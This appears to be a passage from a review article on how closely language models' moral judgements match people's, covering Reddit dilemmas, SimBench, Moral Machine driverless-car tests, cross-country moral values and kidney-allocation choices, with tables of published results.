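Models might disagree with one another roughly as people do. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), an earlier experiment, tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, on 10,826 posts. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

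In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy the morning-after pill for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The seven models gave four different verdicts. Claude Haiku praised the narrator for helping her sister become independent, whereas the top Reddit comment said such lessons belong in a coffee shop, not where a pregnancy is at stake. Most models discussed anxiety and support without considering what the pill was for. The researchers chose this post partly because it produced so many verdicts, so it isn't typical.

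But agreement was generally low. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, GPT-4's agreement with the Reddit verdicts was 0.34 and its agreement with GPT-3.5 was 0.31. Its agreement with itself across repeated runs was much higher, at 0.85. Asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly therefore produces little of the disagreement found among people, and much less disagreement than asking different models.

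Some of that disagreement reflected how commenters were divided. When more of the seven models blamed the narrator, a larger share of commenters did too, on average, and the same held for blaming the other party. But this analysis doesn't compare the group with the best single model on the same measure. Russo and colleagues made that comparison using what they call a council, which draws each reply from a randomly chosen model. The council's average Δ was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for o1, the best single model in their detailed results, a very small but statistically significant lead for the council.

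Models also disagree with one another for reasons that have little to do with morality. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79% of posts, while Mistral 7B's answers often called the word "asshole" too harsh for anyone involved. Both were small models that their developers have long since replaced, but including models with such quirks will widen the spread of answers whether or not people are divided.

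### Why instruction tuning hurts on divided questions

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, looked for the source of the problem in how developers train models. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to economic choices. With P for the human distribution, Q for the model's prediction, U for an even split across the options and TVD for total variation distance, the score is:

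S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

If people split 90 to 10 and the model predicts 80 to 20, the model is off by 0.10 and an even split would be off by 0.40. The model's error is 75% smaller, so it scores 75. The researchers actually divide by the even split's average error across the whole dataset, because its error is zero on any question where people split evenly. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Extra reasoning before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.5.

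The researchers then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when all options are equally popular. On questions with near-consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reaching zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Above that level, the tuned models did worse than the base models. The footbridge dilemma, with a split of 51 to 49, is well inside that range.

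Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training penalises. A base model learns to minimise D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), where p is how often people write something and q is the probability the model gives it. If half of people write "yes" and the model gives "yes" almost no probability, p/q becomes very large, so the model has to give some probability to every common answer. Training on human approval puts q first and minimises D(q‖σ), where σ is a target that favours highly rated replies. Each answer's term is then weighted by q, so a popular answer that the model ignores adds little to the total.

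The theory fits the pattern, but the results don't isolate the effect of tuning because the researchers used a different method for each type of model. They read the base models' predictions from token probabilities and had the tuned models write down percentages, which they had found to work better for tuned models. In a statistical breakdown, they attributed a gain of 6.5 points to tuning's direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to narrower predictions.

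Russo and colleagues sampled single verdicts from tuned models on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which probably makes those models look worse than they are. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that on questions from the General Social Survey, an American opinion poll, models' divergence from the human distribution was 0.056–0.090 when they gave single answers and 0.011–0.023 when they described the whole distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that describing the distribution worked better for most general-purpose models, though not for models trained specifically on human behaviour. But this method can't be a complete solution, since the tuned models in SimBench gave percentages and still did worse than base models on the most divided questions.

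Too little spread in a model's answers also distorts the results of experiments. Psychologists often report an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups, so halving the spread doubles d even if both averages are right. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents a model called Chiron, whose answers have a more realistic spread. Its error on the distributions of answers in held-out studies was 0.076, compared with 0.125–0.164 for the models it was tested against.

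### The values people and models mention

Readers may disagree about the brother's tuition because some think of family loyalty and others of the narrator's children. To compare such reasons, Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in human and model explanations, then grouped them into 60 categories with the help of five human reviewers. The table gives each value's share of all mentions.

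| Value | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten most common values combined | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but models rarely mentioned any others. Style may explain part of this difference, since a model asked for a concise rationale will readily write "autonomy" where a Reddit commenter writes about specific details, such as a brother or a bill.

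The researchers' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model different priorities each time it answers. They first counted how often each value appeared in people's explanations, overall and by topic, and used the counts to build a distribution of value profiles for each topic. The higher a setting called α, the more closely each topic's distribution follows the overall one. For every human verdict on a dilemma, they then drew a random profile from the distribution for its topic and told the model to judge by it. A profile might give family a weight of 0.5, honesty 0.3 and freedom 0.2. It contains no verdict, so the model could have kept its old answer and changed only its justification.

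Profiling reduced the average Δ from the council's 0.22 to 0.08. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11. The second result is the better guide because the first depended heavily on α. The average Δ was 0.08 with α at 10, but 0.14 at 5 and 0.12 at 20.

The reported error of 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas is puzzlingly low. Even if a model had exactly a 50% chance of giving each verdict, chance alone would put 32 independent replies about 0.07 away from an even split on average. The improvement on the 300 new dilemmas is too large for this doubt about one figure to undermine.

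### A whistleblower's motives

Wu and Dreher compared reasons more directly, using ratings of specific motives. In their scenario, a physician, Dr Bauer, either stays silent about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. Each respondent read one of the four endings and rated Bauer on 16 character traits and 12 possible motives, using a six-point scale. The motives covered duty, helping others, personal gain and harming others.

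The human ratings came from two samples in an earlier study. The first had 125 people, recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, and the second had 742 from an online panel. For each sample, Wu and Dreher ran every model 200 times per ending, with persona prompts that matched the sample's mix of ages and genders and its share of students. The table shows the difference in average rating between the three endings in which Bauer reports the fraud and the one in which Bauer stays silent. Its human ratings come from the first sample.

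| | Moral character | Duty | Helping others | Harming others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People rated Bauer's character highest for telling the hospital, followed by the authorities, the newspaper and silence. Three of the models gave the same order, and the other two only swapped endings that they had rated almost equally. Yet every model rated a whistleblower as much keener to help others, while people on average did not. With 125 people, the average human change of −0.01 is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.48), but even the smallest model increase lies outside that range. In the larger sample,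 the change calculated from the published averages is −0.08.

The difference is clearest in the newspaper ending. People rated Bauer's desire to help others at 2.80, lower than when Bauer stayed silent, and the desire to harm others at 3.68. GPT-4o's ratings were 4.79 and 1.76. Shrinking GPT-4o's ratings towards the middle can partly correct the extreme ratings that Grizzard and colleagues found, but it wouldn't help here, because people's ratings of Bauer's helpfulness barely changed between endings.

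The more people thought Bauer wanted to harm others, the lower they rated Bauer's character, by 0.13 to 0.15 points for each extra point of perceived hostility. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, all but Gemini. However, the models' ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, which can weaken such a link by itself. Wu and Dreher tested only one scenario and did not preregister their analyses.

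### Does a predictor need the right reasons?

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with newer models. Three people from a pool of five judged each of 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items. For three of the five types of question, people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list.

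On the questions about duties and excuses, people most often classified the excuse as "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. In one typical item, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, since thieves owe the toll too, while all the models called it morally wrong.

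Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles two respondents both chose, divided by the number that either chose. On everyday wrongs, the overlap between people and models was 0.35, compared with 0.42 between people. The leading models overlapped with one another by 0.69, so their reasons, like their verdicts, vary less than people's. The five human annotators came from a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

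A researcher who only wants to predict the majority verdict on familiar kinds of cases can probably ignore whether a model matches people's disagreements and reasons. Gemini matched about as many verdicts as Claude, although its reasons were further from people's. A model's written reason also may not show what produced its verdict, so an odd reason is weak evidence that its prediction is unreliable.

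Reasons matter more when a new case separates considerations that usually go together. If readers learned that Dr Bauer had wanted Dr Schmitt's job for years, they would presumably think less of Bauer, and a model that barely connects hostility with bad character might not lower its rating enough. Wu and Dreher didn't test this, and a model might respond well once the text states the motive outright. In one of Machidon's items, people and models differed in both their verdicts and their reasons. A seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for having sold him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, as a way of returning a favour. The leading models rejected it, apparently because the customer had no formal obligation.

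On divided questions, people's reasons may be the most useful information for predicting their verdicts, because people who weigh family and independence differently will reach different verdicts. Dynamic Moral Profiling is the best evidence for this. Profiles built from six broad moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty, didn't improve on the earlier methods, which suggests that the specific values matter and that the gain didn't come from random variation in the prompt. Matching the values to the topic also seems to matter, though less. With α at 50, which keeps every topic close to the overall mix of values, the error was 0.14, so a little over half of the improvement from 0.22 to 0.08 remained.

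## Driverless-car dilemmas and moral values across countries

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, knowing that someone will die either way. In a typical scenario, staying on course kills three elderly people crossing on a red signal, while swerving into a barrier kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

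Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to dozens of language models. They usually ask the model what the car should do, not what people would choose, so these tests compare the model's own decisions with the human average.

### Measuring one preference at a time

The scenarios vary nine factors: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or elderly, women or men, fit or large, high or low social status, legal or illegal crossing, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. Software combines these at random, so researchers can estimate the influence of each factor without asking people to state their moral principles.

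Their measure, the *average marginal component effect*, is the change in the chance that the car spares a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. Suppose 1,000 scenarios have people on one side and pets on the other, and visitors spare the people in 800 of them. The chance of survival is 80% for people and 20% for pets, so the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is close to the result from real visitors. An effect of 0 means the attribute makes no difference, 0.9 means visitors spare the people 95% of the time, and 1 means they always spare them.

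To compare a model with people on all nine attributes at once, researchers compute a distance:

D = √Σ(model's effect − human effect)²

### Right direction, wrong strength

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned the scenarios into text and asked four models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the answers closest to people's. Google's PaLM 2 was furthest away and leaned slightly towards saving the smaller group. When asked why, it often gave the false reason that fewer people would die. The study left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never chose either case.

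The follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), covered 52 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They included several generations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Many models shared people's two clearest preferences, for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but these preferences were often stronger or weaker than people's. The table shows approximate effects for two families of OpenAI models.

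| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 family | Most GPT-4o models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over large people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

People would save the humans about four times in five, and GPT-4 did so at least 19 times in 20. This resembles the narrow spread of models' answers on everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o's preference for the young over the elderly was weaker than people's, at 0.2 compared with 0.5.

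Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed two human preferences, favouring large people over fit ones (about −0.5) and low-status people over high-status ones (−0.3). This is an error in a model that simulates respondents, but it may be an improvement on the human average in one that controls a car. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics.

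GPT-4's distance from people was 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the version. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones. Based on the published human effects, a model that chose by coin toss would be 1.1 to 1.2 away from people, since all nine of its effects would be about zero. The typical open model was therefore no closer to the human average than random choice, and Google's two smaller Gemma 2 models were much further away, at about 2.0.

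A large distance can come from opposite preferences or from preferences that are merely too strong, and the distance alone doesn't show which. Newer versions weren't reliably closer. The small Llama model's distance rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, argue that many of these preferences came from how the question was laid out. They first repeated Takemoto's 2024 experiment with the small Llama 2 model and got virtually identical results. Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". When the model gave a valid answer, it now almost always chose "(B)", and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

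A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences if each kind of victim appears equally often under each label. Oh and Demberg checked the code that generated the scenarios and found that it didn't balance the labels this way. In scenarios about group size, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would save the larger group 75% of the time and score +0.5 for saving more lives. It would also seem to favour pets, the elderly, men, and fit and high-status people. In scenarios with passengers on one side and pedestrians on the other, passengers were under the same label all 24,831 times, so always choosing one label could produce an effect as large as 1.

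This casts doubt on some of the odder findings. PaLM 2 seemed to favour humans, women, smaller groups, low-status people and less fit people, which is what a lean towards "Case 2" would produce. Oh and Demberg didn't test PaLM 2, so this remains a suspicion, but it would also explain why the model's stated reasons made no sense. The 2025 study generated its scenarios by the earlier method and doesn't mention balancing the order. It found that Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7) in one version and pedestrians (+0.7) in the next, but a change in the model's preferred label could produce the same result.

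Always choosing the same answer label would produce an effect of only about 0.5 for sparing humans over pets or larger groups over smaller ones, so GPT-4's strongest preferences, with effects above 0.9, must come mostly from the content of the dilemmas. This reasoning doesn't rule out label bias as the source of its 0.4 effect for sparing women over men.

Oh and Demberg then generated balanced scenarios and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time, and most attributes had close to zero effect on their choices. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from those in the 2024 study.

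To see which preferences were stable, the researchers gave four open models 16 versions of the prompt. These swapped the options, changed the labels or punctuation, or asked which case was better "for you". Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, yet it gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of scenarios. The next table covers its answers to pairs of cases that differed in one of six attributes. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which its answers to three prompts weren't all the same: the original prompt, an altered prompt with "Case" labels and the altered prompt with letters.

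| The two groups differ in | Options swapped | Average over seven alterations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans or pets | 4% | 16% |
| Number of lives | 16% | 22% |
| Social status | 39% | 45% |
| Age | 73% | 59% |
| Fitness | 78% | 59% |
| Gender | 76% | 70% |

When the options swapped places, the model's preferences for humans and for more lives mostly held, but its choices by age, fitness and gender were about as unstable as coin tosses. Three coin tosses don't all land the same way 75% of the time.

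The model could follow the task. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, it chose correctly 99% of the time when the options had "Case" labels and 94% of the time when they had letters. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model fails at moral reasoning, and that models should ideally decline to choose in such dilemmas.

The standard that no answer should change is better suited to an adviser than to a model of a population. People favour the young by about 75 to 25, so the answers of three randomly chosen people would include a disagreement 56% of the time. A model that reproduced human disagreement perfectly would therefore look inconsistent on this test. But the order of the options doesn't cause the disagreement among people, so researchers can't count a model's sensitivity to layout as human variety. Presenting every dilemma in both orders and averaging the answers keeps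 position from being mistaken for preference, though it can't give the model a preference it lacks.

The newest large test, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), compared 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but it doesn't settle the matter. The distance between models' judgements and people's shrank in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer (10^−0.10 is 0.79). The fitted line, calculated from the published coefficients, falls from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to 0.7 at a trillion, and drops below the distance for coin-toss answers somewhere between 5 and 11 billion. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the small ones.

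Size explained only half of the variation, and the parameter counts for proprietary models were estimates. The study took its prompts and scenarios from the earlier work and reports no balancing. Takemoto acknowledges that other prompts might change the numbers but expects the trend to hold. It may well hold, but part of it could reflect labels affecting larger models less, since Oh and Demberg found that wording affected the largest open model least.

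### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

People's preferences also vary by country. Awad and colleagues found that countries fell into three broad clusters, and that the differences between countries correlated with their institutions and cultural traits. If models learned morality from text in many languages, their choices might vary in a similar way.

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) tested five models on the driverless-car dilemmas in ten languages. The models' preferences varied by language, and almost all the models differed greatly from people. Llama 3 stood out, partly because it preferred saving fewer people to saving more.

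Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, found nearly the opposite for Llama 3. They tested 19 models in 107 languages, and the three that came closest to people were Llama models, two of them versions of Llama 3. They translated the dilemmas with Google Translate and checked a sample of the translations. They also presented each dilemma in both orders and began the model's reply for it ("it should save...") to discourage refusals. The studies differed in several ways, so the prompts are only one possible reason for the conflict, but Oh and Demberg's results make them an obvious one.

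Jin and colleagues recorded the share of choices that favoured one side on each of six attributes, then computed the distance between each model's six shares and people's. Zero is a perfect match and 2.45 is the worst possible score. Only the three Llama models scored below 0.6, the score a model would get if it were off by about 25 percentage points on each attribute. GPT-4o mini did worst, mainly because its choices were all-or-nothing. For example, it saved humans over pets every time.

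These scores also look poor compared with random choice. Converting the global human effects into shares gives 80% for humans over pets, 75% for the young over the elderly and 55% for women over men. Against these shares, a model that split every choice evenly would score about 0.55. The conversion is rough, because Jin and colleagues used country-level data and slightly different comparisons, but it suggests that few of the 19 models, if any, did clearly better than an even split on this measure. As with the Reddit verdicts, a model that sides with the majority can lose that advantage by being overconfident.

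The study found no sign that models did worse in less widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. However, the researchers had to match languages to countries by number of speakers, and a prompt in Spanish doesn't tell a model whether to answer as someone from Spain or Mexico. The test shows whether the language of a question changes a model's choice, which is at best indirect evidence of what the model could predict about a country.

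### Predicting moral values in 48 countries

A more direct method is to name the country and ask what its people think. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, did this for 48 countries. The human answers came from 90,802 people, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, an account of the study on the news site PsyPost. Participants had rated statements on a five-point scale covering six moral concerns:

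- care (compassion for others)
- equality
- proportionality (rewards that match merit)
- loyalty to one's group
- authority (respect for leaders and traditions)
- purity (avoiding what is degrading)

The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer. They repeated every question ten times, which produced 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

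The GPT models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. Across all six concerns, the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations, so asking in English wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one. The pattern also appeared with a different questionnaire, which divides morality into seven forms of cooperation, and data from 63 countries.

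Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping. They suspect that models were trained on too little text from some societies and fall back on patterns from mostly Western text. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects that the later training that makes chatbots polite and inoffensive also contributes. The study wasn't designed to separate these causes.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model predicts much the same ratings for every country. If people in Nigeria really give higher ratings than people in Canada, its predictions would be too low for Nigeria and too high for Canada, even without any bias specific to either country. The predictions would then vary too little between countries, rather than between people. Checking whether the predictions at least put the countries in the right order could help tell the explanations apart.

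The human data have weaknesses too. The main survey was online, so its participants may be better educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries. People in some countries may also choose higher numbers on rating scales, whatever the statement. A model that didn't account for this habit would mispredict their ratings, but it might still be right about how much they care.

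Results pooled over many countries can hide such errors. Dillion and colleagues' 32-country test of GPT-4.1, for example, mixed differences between questions with differences between countries, so a model could do fairly well by identifying which statements are popular almost everywhere.

In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. Her results make the strongest case against using the models to compare countries. If a model puts Canada 0.3 points too high and Nigeria 0.3 points too low, each estimate might be good enough for a pilot study, but the estimated difference between the countries is off by 0.6 points.

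## Who should get a kidney: predicting one person's moral choices

Researchers trying to predict one person's moral choices, rather than a country's average, often use kidney transplants as a test case. A donated kidney can go to only one patient, reasonable people disagree about which, and a few numbers can describe each candidate. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave such choices to nine language models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and compared their answers with people's answers from three earlier studies.

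The instructions state that the transplant almost always succeeds, and that the patient who does not get the kidney will probably die within a year. In one pair, Patient A is 32 and has two dependent children, Patient B is 18 and has none, and neither drinks. Each model answered 60 times.

| Model | Share of answers choosing the 32-year-old parent |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% |
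| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B | 0% |

(The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its published answers have it choosing a 55-year-old over a 32-year-old every time, which conflicts with the paper's text and may come from a numbering error.)

### How models weigh age, drinking and dependents

This pair is one of 14 from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). In nine of the pairs, the patients differ in only one attribute. Most people chose the younger patient, the lighter drinker or the one with more dependents, and the models' choices generally matched theirs on age and drinking.

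The models were much less reliable about dependents. Given two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with one child and one with two, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the parent of one 92% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro split almost evenly on that pair, yet always chose a parent of two over a patient with no children. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models agreed with people when only dependents differed, but not when age and drinking differed too. Swapping the order of the two patients or hiding a model's earlier answers from it also changed some models' choices, almost always in pairs that differed in dependents.

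As in the driverless-car tests, the models' answers varied too little. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while models went against their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6% of answers. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing 60 answers from one model with answers from 60 different people on the grounds that many users would consult the same deployed model. That is reasonable for a model used as an adviser, but it doesn't cover simulations that use persona prompts.

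### When one attribute decides

In a second experiment, Dickerson and colleagues tested how models weigh patients' attributes against each other. They used eight profiles that combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Each model compared the profiles in all 28 possible pairs, as 289 people had done in an earlier study.

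People as a group give age the most weight, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Several models came close to a *lexicographic* rule, in which the first attribute decides and the others matter only when the first is tied. DeepSeek-V3 chose the younger patient in about 97% of the pairs that differed in age. In pairs that differed in drinking, Llama 3.3 70B chose the lighter drinker about 95% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 93%. These percentages are calculated from the published win rates.

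The human figures pool 289 respondents, which makes the contrast between models and people less clear. Suppose 60% of people always choose the younger patient and 40% always choose the lighter drinker. Asked to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, the group would split 60 to 40 and seem to balance age against drinking, although each person considered only one of them. To show that people weigh several attributes and that models don't, researchers would have to compare the models with individuals.

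The models' priorities also depended on whether they had access to their previous answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they did, but age strictly before drinking when they answered each question separately, so neither ranking should be described as the model's values.

### The option to flip a coin

People don't always want to choose between patients. In a pilot study, McElfresh and colleagues showed 62 people 15 pairs of patients and asked them to pick who should get a kidney or to flip a coin. The participants chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). Another 60 people saw the same pairs without the coin option.

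At least some people who would flip a coin to choose between two patients lean towards one of them but would rather not act on it. If people flipped coins only when they had no preference, splitting the coin votes evenly between the two patients should reproduce the results of the group without a coin. But the more popular patient received 83% of the votes when people had to choose, and only 77% when the coin votes were split. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most would rather flip a coin if they can.

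In a larger study, the researchers tried to work out why each person flipped the coin. They assumed that people score each patient on age, drinking and dependents, then fitted several rules to each person's answers. Of the 106 people who ever used the coin, the best-fitting rule for 29 was to flip when the two patients' scores were close, and for another 22 it was to flip when both scores were high. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State article (Fetzer, 2026), Hadi Hosseini, who led the study of language models, suggests that people may also flip because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome.

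The language models hardly ever flipped the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it most, but still much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but none of these made indecision common. Hiding the earlier answers had a small effect. With those answers hidden, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 always flipped the coin on one pair that differed only in drinking, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on two.

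The kidney has to go to one of the patients, so a model that always picks someone isn't necessarily making a mistake. But it would give a doctor or relative an equally firm answer for a close call and an obvious one, and they might stop deliberating too soon.

### Training on 3,960 choices

Dickerson and colleagues then tested whether training on people's choices would help. They used data from McElfresh's larger study, in which 132 people each judged a different set of 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents.

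The researchers used each person's first 30 choices for training (3,960 examples) and held out the last 10 (1,320 examples). Each example consisted of the task description, the two patients and the person's choice. They fine-tuned four open models with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The models went through the training examples once and then predicted the held-out choices.

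For comparison, the researchers trained two much simpler programs, a small neural network and a decision tree, on the same data. The decision tree sorts cases using a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the patients. The last two columns come from a second group of 132 people, who could also flip a coin.

| | Two options, before training | Two options, after | With a coin, before training | With a coin, after |
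| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Before training, all four models did little better than guessing between the two patients. This fits the earlier results, because two randomly generated patients usually differ in several attributes at once, so predicting the choice requires knowing how people weigh those attributes against each other. After training, Qwen-3-14B improved by almost 19 points, but only to about the level of a decision tree with four questions.

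These scores measure how well a model has learned preferences that the 132 people share, not whether it can predict individuals. The input describes the patients but contains nothing about the person choosing, so a model has to make the same prediction for everyone who sees a given pair. Even the best possible model of this kind would be wrong about everyone who prefers the less popular patient. In McElfresh's pilot study, which used different pairs, 17% of the votes went to the less popular patient when people had to choose.

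The coin results show the same limitation. After training, the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of people's flips. Whether someone flips depends heavily on who they are, and 26 of the 132 people never did. Without information about who is answering, a model can learn roughly how often people flip but not which people will.

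### Twenty examples from one person

In an appendix, Dickerson and colleagues report a separate test of predicting individuals' choices. They put 20 of a person's choices into the prompt and asked the model to answer the other 20 pairs as that person would. For each person, they also fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the same 20 choices. The table shows accuracy on the other 20 pairs, without the coin option.

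| | No examples | 20 examples from the same person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

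The 20 example choices lowered the eight language models' accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. The examples clearly contained useful information, since the simple programs did far better with the same 20 choices. Those programs start with no built-in priorities about who should get a kidney, and fitting adjusts them to reproduce the person's answers as closely as they can. A language model given the examples in a prompt has to infer the person's priorities from them, and nothing forces its answers to agree with the examples.

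The personal decision tree (76.6%) was no more accurate than the tree trained on everyone's choices (77.6%). The two tests held out different answers, so the one-point difference means little, but the similar scores suggest that much of what a tree learns from one person's choices is what most people think. A language model could therefore have scored in the high seventies without personalising its predictions, just by using the shared preferences visible in almost anyone's 20 examples. Most of the models failed to pick up even those preferences. The neural network gives a better idea of what personal data adds. It scored 82.4% when fitted to one person and 76.6% when fitted to everyone. The gap was larger when people could flip a coin (76.1% and 66.6%), as one would expect if some people flip often and others never do.

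Dickerson and colleagues conclude that a few examples in a prompt don't reliably recover an individual's preferences. This holds for these models and this prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest of the proprietary models, gained almost six points, so later models may do better. A chatbot that can run code could also fit a decision tree itself. The task suits simple programs unusually well because three numbers describe each patient. If a dilemma were written as a paragraph, someone would have to turn it into attributes before a tree could use it.

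### How predictable one person is

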